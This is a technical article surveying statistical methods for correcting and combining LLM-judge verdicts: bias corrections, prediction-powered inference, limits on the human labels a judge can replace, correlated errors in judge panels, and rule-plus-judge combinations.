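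They suggest first checking about ten right answers and ten wrong ones to get rough error rates, then using this ratio to divide the remaining checks. For the invented judge and a raw score of 84%, the rule would assign about 150 of 200 checks to right answers and 50 to wrong ones. This is difficult in practice because nobody knows whether an answer is right until a person has checked it. A team can follow the rule without much extra checking only if it has a stock of answers with known labels or can construct some.

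Lee and colleagues tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They estimated the win rates of six models and measured the judge's errors separately for each model on a random 10% of the comparisons. The correction removed most of the bias, and the intervals contained the true win rate between 95% and 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

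This noise can make a ranking worse. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never put the six models in the correct order in 100 random splits of the data, while the corrected scores did so in 37. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw scores gave the correct order in 86 splits, and correction reduced this to 46. When 40% of the comparisons went into the human-checked set, correction helped GPT-4.1 too, raising the number of correctly ordered splits from 61 to 75. A small human-checked set is therefore most useful when the judge's bias is large.

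A team could also ignore the judge and average its human labels. With 200 randomly chosen answers, half of them right, the interval is 50% plus or minus 7 points, narrower than the corrected judge's 9. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge gives the narrower interval. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85%. At 90%, it beats the human average only when the judged model's true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. On Chatbot Arena, none of their seven judges met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

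### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction can do worse than plain human labelling because it uses the human-checked set only to estimate the judge's error rates. If that set is a random sample of the model's answers, the human labels also give a direct estimate of the share of answers that are right, which the correction doesn't use.

Prediction-powered inference, which the statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this information. It starts from the judge's average on the unchecked answers and adds the average difference between the human label and the judge's label on the checked ones:

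$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}(\hat Z)}_{\text{unchecked}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}(Z - \hat Z)}_{\text{checked}}.$$

Suppose the judge accepts 60% of the unchecked answers. Among 200 checked answers, it accepts 122 and people accept 104, so its acceptance rate is 9 points too high. Subtracting this from 60% gives an estimate of 51%. A refined version, PPI++, adjusts the weight given to the judge's verdicts. If they are only weakly correlated with the true labels, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the average of the human labels.

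The next table compares the methods, each given 200 human labels and unlimited verdicts from the invented judge, on a model that is right half the time.

| Method | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 8.9 points |
| Human labels alone | 6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 5.5 points |

PPI++ also did best in Fiedler's comparison. In math, its estimates were within about 1.2 points of the true gap. In biology, they correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points when the true gap was 4.8. All of these estimates used one random split of the questions into checked and unchecked, so an unlucky split may explain part of the error.

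Unlike the older Rogan–Gladen correction, this method requires the checked answers to resemble the unchecked ones. Suppose a team reuses a human-checked set in which only 25% of the answers are right. The invented judge accepts 45% of that set, so its score there is 20 points too high. Subtracting 20 points from its raw score of 60% gives 40%, although the true rate is 50%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 50%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason, but they assume that those two rates stay the same across sets of answers. If the rates depend on something measurable, such as answer length, a team can correct short and long answers separately and combine the results.

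### Using ranges for the judge's errors

Estimates of sensitivity and specificity based on few human labels can be far off, and the correction then magnifies the mistake. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, require only a range for each of the judge's error rates. Simple arithmetic can turn such a range into bounds on the true rate. If a team knows that the judge's specificity on the second model is between 60% and 70%, a raw score of 65% means that the true rate is between 50% and 58%.

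Shen and colleagues' method goes further and produces a single estimate. It picks the combination of true rate and judge error rates, within allowed ranges, that makes the observed human labels and judge verdicts most probable. The ranges could come from outside knowledge of the judge, but Shen and colleagues calculate them from the human-checked set, so their version still needs human labels. They use 75% credible intervals, which should contain the true value three times in four. If a judge labelled 18 of 20 right answers correctly, the method would restrict its sensitivity to between about 78% and 94%. Checking more cases narrows the range.

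A range that misses the true error rate introduces some bias, which Shen and colleagues accept in return for less noise. Mean squared error, which combines bias and noise, fell by a modest amount, up to about 9% compared with other methods. It fell by up to about 30% when they grouped answers by the judge's confidence and used a separate range for each group, with the largest gains where human labels were scarcest. Taking ranges from a different model would bring back the problem with shared corrections. For example, a range of 65% to 75% includes the judge's specificity on the first invented model but not on the second.

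### The most that a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many human labels a judge can replace. The limit applies when the judge's verdicts match the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test answers correctly. In that case, no unbiased method that combines a random human-checked sample with the judge's verdicts can cut the number of human labels needed for a given precision by more than half, even with unlimited verdicts.

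The first part of the proof shows that the number of human labels a judge can save depends on the correlation $\rho$ between its verdicts and the true labels. A judge can reduce the number of labels needed for a given precision by a factor of at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$, and PPI++ reaches this limit. For the invented judge and a model that is right half the time, $\rho^2$ is 0.375, so 200 labels with the judge can give the same precision as 320 without it.

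The second part shows that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half under the stated condition. Let $r$ be the probability that an answer is right, given the judge's verdict. For the invented judge, $r$ is 75% for an accepted answer and 12.5% for a rejected one. The variance of the true label is $\theta(1-\theta)$ before the verdict and the average of $r(1-r)$ after it.

Now imagine guessing each label at random, choosing "right" with probability $r$. The guess would be wrong with probability $2r(1-r)$. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge is no better than the model, these guesses are wrong at least as often as the model is, so the average of $2r(1-r)$ is at least $1-\theta$. It follows that

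$$1-\rho^2 = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\,[r(1-r)]}{\theta(1-\theta)} \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\theta)/2}{\theta(1-\theta)} = \frac{1}{2\theta} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}.$$

At least half of the variance is still there after the verdict, and only human labels can reduce it.

Suppose that a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and that a judge rejects all 10 wrong answers but also 10 right ones. The judge is correct 90% of the time, yet half of its rejections are mistakes. When a model rarely errs, a judge with the same error rate makes as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to find. In this example, each human label combined with the judge's scores is as informative as 1.8 human labels without them.

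Shared errors can greatly reduce the saving in human labels. In an earlier example, a judge and a model were each 90% accurate and often gave the same wrong answer. With that judge, each human label is as useful as 1.4 labels without a judge. If the two had never given the same wrong answer, the figure would be 3.1. This is above the limit of two because the judge would then grade about 96% of the model's answers correctly, so the condition for that limit would not hold. Dorner and colleagues consider an extreme case with yes-or-no questions, where a better model correctly answers every question that the judge does. The judge then shares all of the model's errors, and each human label is as useful as at most 1.125 labels without a judge.

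They also measured the savings on real models from 2024. On MMLU and MT-Bench, with yes-or-no verdicts, the factor stayed below two except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below two on MMLU. These figures are old, but the theorem applies to any generation of models.

A more accurate judge can save more human labels. If it makes a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to $2/\varepsilon$, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could reduce the number of human labels needed to a quarter at best. The condition compares the judge's accuracy in grading with the model's accuracy in answering, so the limit also doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The limit matters most for a developer's newest model on hard questions.

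### What remains uncorrected

All of these methods correct the judge's average score but not its individual verdicts. The invented judge's corrected score is exactly right, but the 600 answers it accepted still include 150 wrong ones, and the formula doesn't identify them. People have to check particular cases to find them, and choosing those cases is a separate problem.

The methods also assume that the human labels are correct. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, but the reviewers also accept one in ten of the wrong ones. As the human-checked set grew, every method described here would approach 55%, the share the reviewers would accept, instead of the true 50%, and the interval around 55% would narrow. If the same persuasive wrong answers fool both the reviewers and the judge, the judge's measured specificity will also be too high.

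## Panels of judges and the number of independent votes

Many teams have several judges evaluate the same output and take a majority vote to improve individual verdicts as well as the average score. They hope that when one judge is wrong, most of the others will be right. How well this works depends on how often the judges are wrong about the same cases.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The argument for majority voting goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions. Every voter chooses one of two options, all voters are equally likely to be right, and they are right more often than wrong. They also vote independently: given the right answer, one voter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. If an odd number $k$ of voters are each right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

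$$P_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{k-i}.$$

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make errors independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such judges, the figure is 90.1%. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) explains that the theorem behind these figures, Condorcet's jury theorem, has two parts. The majority is right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. The second part can hold even when voters differ in ability, provided they are better than chance on average. Losing independence does much more harm, because a single source that influences many voters can limit the group's accuracy however large the group becomes. For language models, overlapping training data could be such a source.

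### The effective number of votes

Language models often give the same wrong answer, so their votes are not independent. The effective number of votes accounts for this by giving the number of independent judges whose average would be as stable as the panel's.

Let $e_j$ be 1 if judge $j$ is wrong about a case and 0 if it is right. Suppose that each $e_j$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and that each pair of judges has error correlation $\rho$. The share of the panel that is wrong about a case is the average of the $e_j$, and its variance is

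$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_j e_j\Big) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,[1+(k-1)\rho].$$

For $n$ independent judges, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

When correlations differ between pairs of judges, $\rho$ is their mean. Nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391 have 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. As the number of judges $k$ grows, the number of effective votes approaches $1/\rho$, which is about 2.6 here.

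| Judges | Effective votes at a correlation of 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| Unlimited | 2.56 |

*RoPoLL* (2026), which derives the same formula, uses committees of three judges for this reason. With correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, a fourth or fifth judge adds little.

### Nine judges from seven model families

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The panel consisted of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, MNLI, each judge read two statements and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their most common answer as the true label. The 1,000 items were split equally between low, medium and high disagreement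 among people.

To estimate how accurate independent judges would be, Kohli recorded how often each judge gave each label for each true label, separately for the three levels of human disagreement. Kohli then simulated the panel by drawing each judge's vote independently from these frequencies. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real majority. Differences in difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained 6.8% of this gap.

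Kohli repeated the test on a similar dataset (SNLI), on a task with two possible explanations of a story (AlphaNLI), and on RewardBench.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

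The best single judge matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three, although identifying that judge requires the true labels.

On MNLI, the judges were unanimous on 319 items, and their verdict was right on 90.9% of these. On the other 681, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimity was therefore a useful sign, but a much weaker one than the theorem implies. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the probability that a unanimous panel is right when there are two options and the judges are independent and equally accurate:

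$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If nine judges are each right 68% of the time and make errors independently, their unanimous verdict on a question with two options is right 99.9% of the time. In Kohli's simulation with MNLI's three options, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with the 9.1% observed.

The three most correlated pairs were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.588), and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (0.564), each combining models from different companies. The two OpenAI models correlated at 0.437 and the two Llama models at 0.435, while pairs from different families averaged 0.389. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges with 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the average of 2.09 for sets of seven drawn from the nine. The best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

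Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the mean correlation from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that the models reason in similar ways and so make the same mistakes. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness all left the effective number of independent votes between 2.15 and 2.18.

A much larger panel did no better. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models and found 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI.

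### From correlation to accuracy

The effective number describes the variance of an average, so putting 2.18 voters into Condorcet's formula would not give the panel's accuracy. For that, Yang and colleagues used a beta-binomial model in their study of repeated votes by one judge. Instead of giving every case the same chance $p$ of a correct vote, the model draws a separate chance for each case from a beta distribution with parameters

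$$\alpha = p\left(\frac{1}{\rho}-1\right), \qquad \beta = (1-p)\left(\frac{1}{\rho}-1\right).$$

When $\rho$ is high, the chance of a correct vote is close to 0 or 1 for most cases, so nearly all votes on a given case are right or nearly all are wrong. The correlation between repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges on LLMBar and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Condorcet's formula missed the juries' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, while the beta-binomial model missed it by 0.8 and 0.4.

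The model also fits Kohli's mixed panel surprisingly well. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI. With a correlation of 0.391, the model predicts that all nine will be right on 29% of items and all nine wrong on about 5%, and Kohli observed 29.0% and 5.1%. The model also predicts a majority accuracy of about 71%, which would rise only to about 72% with unlimited judges of the same kind.

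### Ambiguous items

Some of these "errors" are debatable, because the most common human label is not always correct. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the people chose the most common label. On average across the 51, 35% of people gave the same answer as the panel.

Ambiguity can't explain most of the dependence, though. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges still had only 2.67 effective votes. The figure was lower still on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing ten human labels independently for each item, so any correlation within these panels comes entirely from some items being harder than others. The simulated panels had 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, which implies a correlation of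 about 0.08. The models' correlation was almost five times as high.

Li and colleagues avoided the majority label by comparing how the judges' votes and the human labels were split. On MNLI, the 32 judges came about as close to the human split as 2.3 randomly chosen people would, and on SNLI as close as 3.75. The panel looks somewhat better by this measure, but still falls far short of 32 independent raters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that pooled human labels often make judges appear to match or surpass people where human raters disagree.

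### The average judge and the best judge

Panels became popular after Pat Verga and colleagues reported in 2024 that a panel of smaller models from different families could outperform a single large judge. Kohli points out that their comparison was with the average individual judge, which a panel beats easily. Kohli's own panel beat its average judge by 4.5 points on MNLI. A panel is a sensible protection against choosing a bad judge when a team has no labelled cases and so doesn't know which judge is best. With a few hundred labelled cases, the team could often do better by finding the best judge and using it alone.

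Some panels do beat their best member:

- *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product descriptions. They amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. The error correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so a new family helped more than a new prompt.
- *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers that gave one model different information about speakers at council meetings. Their accuracies were 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7%, and the majority vote reached 87.7%. With independent errors, at least two of the three would have been right 94.3% of the time.
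- In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of preferences about advertising in chatbot replies, eight judges voting together scored 47.87% and 50.43% on two measures. The best single judges scored 48.14% and 50.32%.

Choosing panel members for their differences may help a little, if at all. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced at most two. The best replacements raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the judges' errors more varied. The judges removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, while their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The researchers chose and scored these panels on the same items, so part of the gain might disappear on new ones.

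### Dawid–Skene estimation

A majority vote gives a weak judge as much influence as a strong one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each rater is without an answer key. It works as follows:

1. Give every case a provisional label, usually the majority vote.
2. Treat these labels as true, and count how often each judge gives each label for each true label. Also count how common each true label is.
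3. Use these rates to calculate the probability of each possible true label for every case.
4. Recalculate the rates, weighting each case by these probabilities, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the results stop changing.

If $\pi_y$ is the frequency of label $y$ and $C^{(j)}_{y,v}$ is how often judge $j$ votes $v$ when the true label is $y$, step 3 uses

$$\Pr(Y=y \mid \text{votes}) \;\propto\; \pi_y \prod_j C^{(j)}_{y,\,v_j}.$$

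Suppose that right and wrong answers are equally common, judge A is correct 90% of the time, and judges B and C are each correct 70% of the time. A accepts an answer that B and C reject. Multiplying the probabilities of the three votes gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081 if the answer is right and 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049 if it is wrong. The answer is therefore right with probability 62%, so the method sides with A against the majority.

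Multiplying the rates is valid only if the judges err independently. Suppose instead that B and C, the two weaker judges, always vote the same way. Their vote is then always the majority, so step 1 adopts it as the provisional label. Step 2 gives B and C a perfect record and counts every disagreement as A's mistake. Step 3 returns the same labels, so the procedure stops without correcting these estimates.

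Real judges are less extreme, but the method can still go wrong with them. On MNLI, Dawid–Skene estimation lowered the accuracy of Kohli's panel from 72.0% to 70.7%. The method's best result was on AlphaNLI, where it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% and closed about a tenth of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on labelled items gave 72.2% on MNLI, so not knowing each judge's accuracy was not the main problem.

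Dawid–Skene estimation can also be overconfident. Yanran Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, applied it to 38 judges on JudgeBench. Its labels were right 70.9% of the time, but its probabilities had a log loss of 1.68. Log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes, and lower is better; giving every answer a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

The method can work better if its initial rates come from human labels instead of a majority vote. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) set these rates from 400 human-labelled cases when it used the method to combine two language-model classifiers. The method also assumes that each case has one true label, and *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) notes that it therefore loses the spread of human opinion on ambiguous cases.

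### Information in the pattern of agreement

Kohli concludes that the problem is the correlation between judges, not the way their votes are combined. A theorem presented the same year at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, seems to contradict this by showing that correlations can carry information about the true label.

A panel with few effective votes can still identify harmful replies accurately if its votes are combined by a rule other than majority. Suppose half of a set of replies are harmful. On each harmful reply, nine judges all copy the result of one coin toss, and on each harmless reply, each judge tosses its own coin. Every judge is right half the time, and so is the majority. The error correlation is 0.5, so the panel has 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8, effective votes. But a rule that labels a reply harmful whenever all nine judges agree, whether they all vote harmful or all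 vote harmless, would catch every harmful reply and wrongly flag, on average, one harmless reply in 256.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove two theorems about methods that assume judges vote independently. In the first, each judge votes "yes" half the time whatever the true label, but the judges agree with each other much more under one label than under the other. If a share $\pi$ of cases are positive, a method that assumes independence has an error rate of $\min(\pi, 1-\pi)$, the same as always guessing the more common label, while the error of the best possible rule falls to zero as the number of judges grows. In the second theorem, each judge is better than chance, but on some positive cases most of the panel votes "no" together. A method that assumes independence counts these votes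 as strong evidence for the wrong label, and the error remains however many judges are added.

The researchers describe the judges with Ising models, which physicists developed to study magnets and which give each pair of judges a tendency to agree or disagree. With $J_j$ equal to 1 for a "yes" vote and 0 for a "no", the best rule under such a model says "yes" when

$$b_0 + \sum_j a_j J_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk} J_j J_k \ge 0.$$

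A weighted vote has only the first two terms. The third adds or subtracts evidence when a particular pair of judges both vote "yes". If each pair's tendency to agree is the same under both true labels, the third term is zero and the best rule is a weighted vote, but with weights that allow for the correlations.

They tested these rules with ten judges on three tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is correct. Every method estimated its weights without true labels.

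| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising model, same pair tendencies | Ising model, different pair tendencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the simpler Ising model, which is still a weighted vote, so the practical gain came mainly from better weights. Letting the pair tendencies depend on the true label, as in the theorems, added little more than a point on two tasks and made results slightly worse on the third. The table omits the best single judge, which beat the panel on three of Kohli's four datasets.

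Kohli's result and the theorem are compatible. The effective number of votes is calculated from the variance of an equally weighted average, so it does not limit what another function of the votes can recover. The nine coin-tossing judges have fewer than two effective votes, yet together they identify the label almost perfectly. Kohli's main comparison covered majority voting, Dawid–Skene estimation and weighting by accuracy, none of which models the correlations. A fourth method, which did model them, raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Kohli's claim that no weighting could extract a third independent vote from the panel is therefore too strong in general, though it may be nearly true of Kohli's nine judges on those tasks.

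Modelling the correlations also requires more data. Ten judges form 45 pairs, and the fuller model estimates each pair's tendency to agree under each label. The researchers used between 1,000 and 3,000 cases per task. The estimates would become unreliable if the judges or the kind of output changed.

They also found stronger links between models from the same company than Kohli did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the most strongly linked pair on all three tasks. Kohli couldn't have found this link because his panel had only one Claude model. Both studies still found substantial dependence between models from different companies on most tasks.

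### Weak judges and calibration

Even a bad judge can be useful if its error rate is known. A judge that picks the wrong one of two answers 70% of the time is as informative as one that picks the right answer 70% of the time, because its verdicts can be reversed. With independent judges, the best weight for a judge of accuracy $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is negative below 50% and zero at 50%. Yanran Li also proves that adding a judge can never worsen the best possible probability estimate, since the estimate need not use the extra votes. This assumes that the team knows the judges' reliability exactly, but a team can only estimate it from labelled cases.

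Li compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with their three, five or ten most accurate members. Without further correction, dropping the weak judges helped. On JudgeBench, the full panel was right 73.9% of the time and the top five 79.3%. Li then calibrated the panels' probabilities, using labelled cases to adjust them to match how often the panels were right. After calibration, the full panel had a lower log loss than the top five (0.016 against 0.019), and this was also true on the other three benchmarks.

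Those losses are suspiciously low. A log loss of 0.016 means giving the right answer a probability of about 98%, yet before calibration the same panel was wrong on a quarter of the pairs. The correction only rescales the panel's single score with three fitted numbers. If the first and second answers were each better about half the time, this rescaling would not normally remove nearly all the mistakes. It could if almost every pair had the same true label, because fitting could then produce a correction that predicts that label whatever the votes were. The theoretical point about weak judges is sound, but the measured advantage needs to be tested again on pairs with balanced labels.

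### Judges that work differently

If language models are too similar to provide independent votes, another kind of evaluator might do better. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared two decision models (TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider) with three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on 5,003 judgements from seven benchmarks with human labels. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, whereas the language models reasoned before answering.

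They took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded ratings, 84 in all, and checked whether the three language models gave the same wrong rating. For comparison, they calculated how often each language model gave that rating on other cases with the same criterion and true label.

| Decision model | Verdicts that repeated its error | Expected if errors were independent |
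|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3% |
| Decider | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 47.9% |

Human disagreement accounts for some of this overlap. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on sets with several raters, 62 were on cases where the raters disagreed. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, the language models repeated the Decider's errors no more often than expected.

The overlap left little to gain from combining the two kinds of judge. The researchers simulated cascades, in which a decision model settles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. A cascade can be more accurate than the language model alone only if the decision model correctly settles some cases that the language model would get wrong. Jev correctly settled at most 14 such cases in the best cascade on each set of graded ratings. Even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight,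 no cascade that started with Jev and passed cases to these three judges beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. The median verdict of all the judges was never significantly more accurate than the verdict of the most accurate one. On most sets, though, the cascades matched the best language-model judge for less than half its cost.

These decision models may not be different enough to settle the question. The Decider is a further-trained version of the language model Qwen3.8-27B, and another OpenAI model from the same series as Luna labelled part of the Decider's training data. TypeSafe doesn't disclose how it trained Jev. A judge that answers in a different format can still have learned from much the same text. A stronger test would use an evaluator with its own source of evidence, such as a program that runs the code under review or a person who looks up the disputed fact.

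## Combining written rules with model judges

Language models share many mistakes, partly because they learned from similar text. A written rule works differently, so it might make different mistakes. It misses right answers in forms its author didn't foresee. A model judge can recognise a right answer in almost any form, but it may also accept a wrong one that sounds right.

*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) compares text-matching rules and a judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with trained human assessors who graded search results from 0 to 3. It gives an example of a mistake by the rules and one by the judge. One query was about what cold bridging is. A passage explained that heat and cold travel across any part of a wall that isn't insulation. The rules gave it 0 because it didn't contain the phrase "cold bridge", "heat bridge" or "thermal bridge", while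 the judge and the assessors gave it 2. Another query was for the name of a baby nurse. The judge gave 2 to a passage saying that the name Fatima means "baby's nurse", while the rules and the assessors gave it 0.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) measured both tendencies on 750 answers to mathematics problems. The table includes a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score and accepts it if the score passes a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that are accepted, or 1 minus specificity.

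| Classifier | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 10.1% | 0.3% | 97.5% |
| More flexible rule | 68.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Language model trained to check answers | 49.5% | 6.3% | 89.3% |
| Reward model, low threshold | 91.7% | 46.4% | 67.7% |
| Reward model, high threshold | 62.4% | 18.1% | 78.5% |

Many of these problems were in the set because rules tend to reject correct answers to them, so the rules would do better on ordinary problems.

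There are exceptions to both tendencies. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of the checkers that developers use to train models. They conclude that whether a checker tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a rule or a model. Software tests, for example, are rules, but they often accept faulty programs because no test covers the fault. The reward model in the table behaved quite differently in another study, where it accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. A team therefore has to measure the errors of its own rule and judge before deciding how to combine them.

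### "Either", "both" and the cascade

The simplest combinations accept an answer if either classifier accepts it, or only if both do. Medical researchers combine diagnostic tests in the same two ways. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives "believe the positive" as another name for the "either" rule and "believe the negative" for the "both" rule.

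Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the two classifiers' sensitivities, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ their false-positive rates. If their errors are independent once the true label is known, then

$$S_{\text{either}} = 1-(1-s_1)(1-s_2), \qquad F_{\text{either}} = 1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2),$$

$$S_{\text{both}} = s_1 s_2, \qquad F_{\text{both}} = f_1 f_2.$$

Suppose a rule has a sensitivity of 0.86 and a false-positive rate of 0.005, and a judge has a sensitivity of 0.92 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. The last two columns show the errors expected on 500 right and 500 wrong answers.

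| Design | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.860 | 0.005 | 70 | 2.5 |
| Judge alone | 0.920 | 0.100 | 40 | 50 |
| Either | 0.989 | 0.105 | 5.6 | 52 |
| Both | 0.791 | 0.0005 | 104 | 0.25 |

"Either" makes the fewest errors here, about 58 compared with 72.5 for the rule alone, but this depends on how many answers are right. If only 100 of the 1,000 were right, "either" would make about 95 errors and the rule alone 18.5. With these rates, adding the judge reduces total errors only if more than about 44% of the answers are right.

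One kind of error may also matter more than the other. A team searching for every harmful reply, with people to check the results, would probably choose "either". A team that automatically suspends users based on a classifier's flags would have more reason to choose "both".

In a cascade, the second classifier receives only the cases the first has not settled. If the rule's acceptances are final and the judge reads only what the rule rejects, the labels are exactly those of "either". If the rule's rejections are final and the judge reads only what the rule accepts, they are exactly those of "both". These two cascades only save money, because the judge reads fewer answers. In the example, it would read about 570 of the 1,000 answers in the first case and 430 in the second. Other cascades change the labels. For example, the first classifier may accept or reject the cases it is confident about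 and pass the rest to a judge or a panel of judges, as in some work on models' written reasoning.

### When the rule and the judge miss the same answers

The figures for "either" and "both" assume that the classifiers' errors are independent, so calculating them requires only each classifier's error rates. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that manufacturers of medical tests typically don't report how their tests' errors depend on each other. Separate evaluations of a rule and a judge don't measure this dependence either.

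If some right answers are hard for both classifiers, the judge will accept a smaller share of the right answers that the rule rejected than of right answers in general. Suppose it accepts only half of those the rule rejected. The sensitivity of "either" is then 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.93 instead of 0.989. On 500 right and 500 wrong answers, the judge would add 35 right answers and about 50 wrong ones to those the rule accepted, so the combination would make more errors than the rule alone.

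The same dependence helps "both". The judge still accepts 92% of right answers overall, of which 7 points are answers that the rule missed. The other 85 points are answers that both accept, so the sensitivity of "both" rises from 0.791 to 0.85. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives the general formulas. With $c$ for the covariance between the two classifiers' verdicts on right answers,

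$$S_{\text{either}} = 1-(1-s_1)(1-s_2)-c, \qquad S_{\text{both}} = s_1 s_2 + c.$$

In the example, $c$ is about 0.059, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.62.

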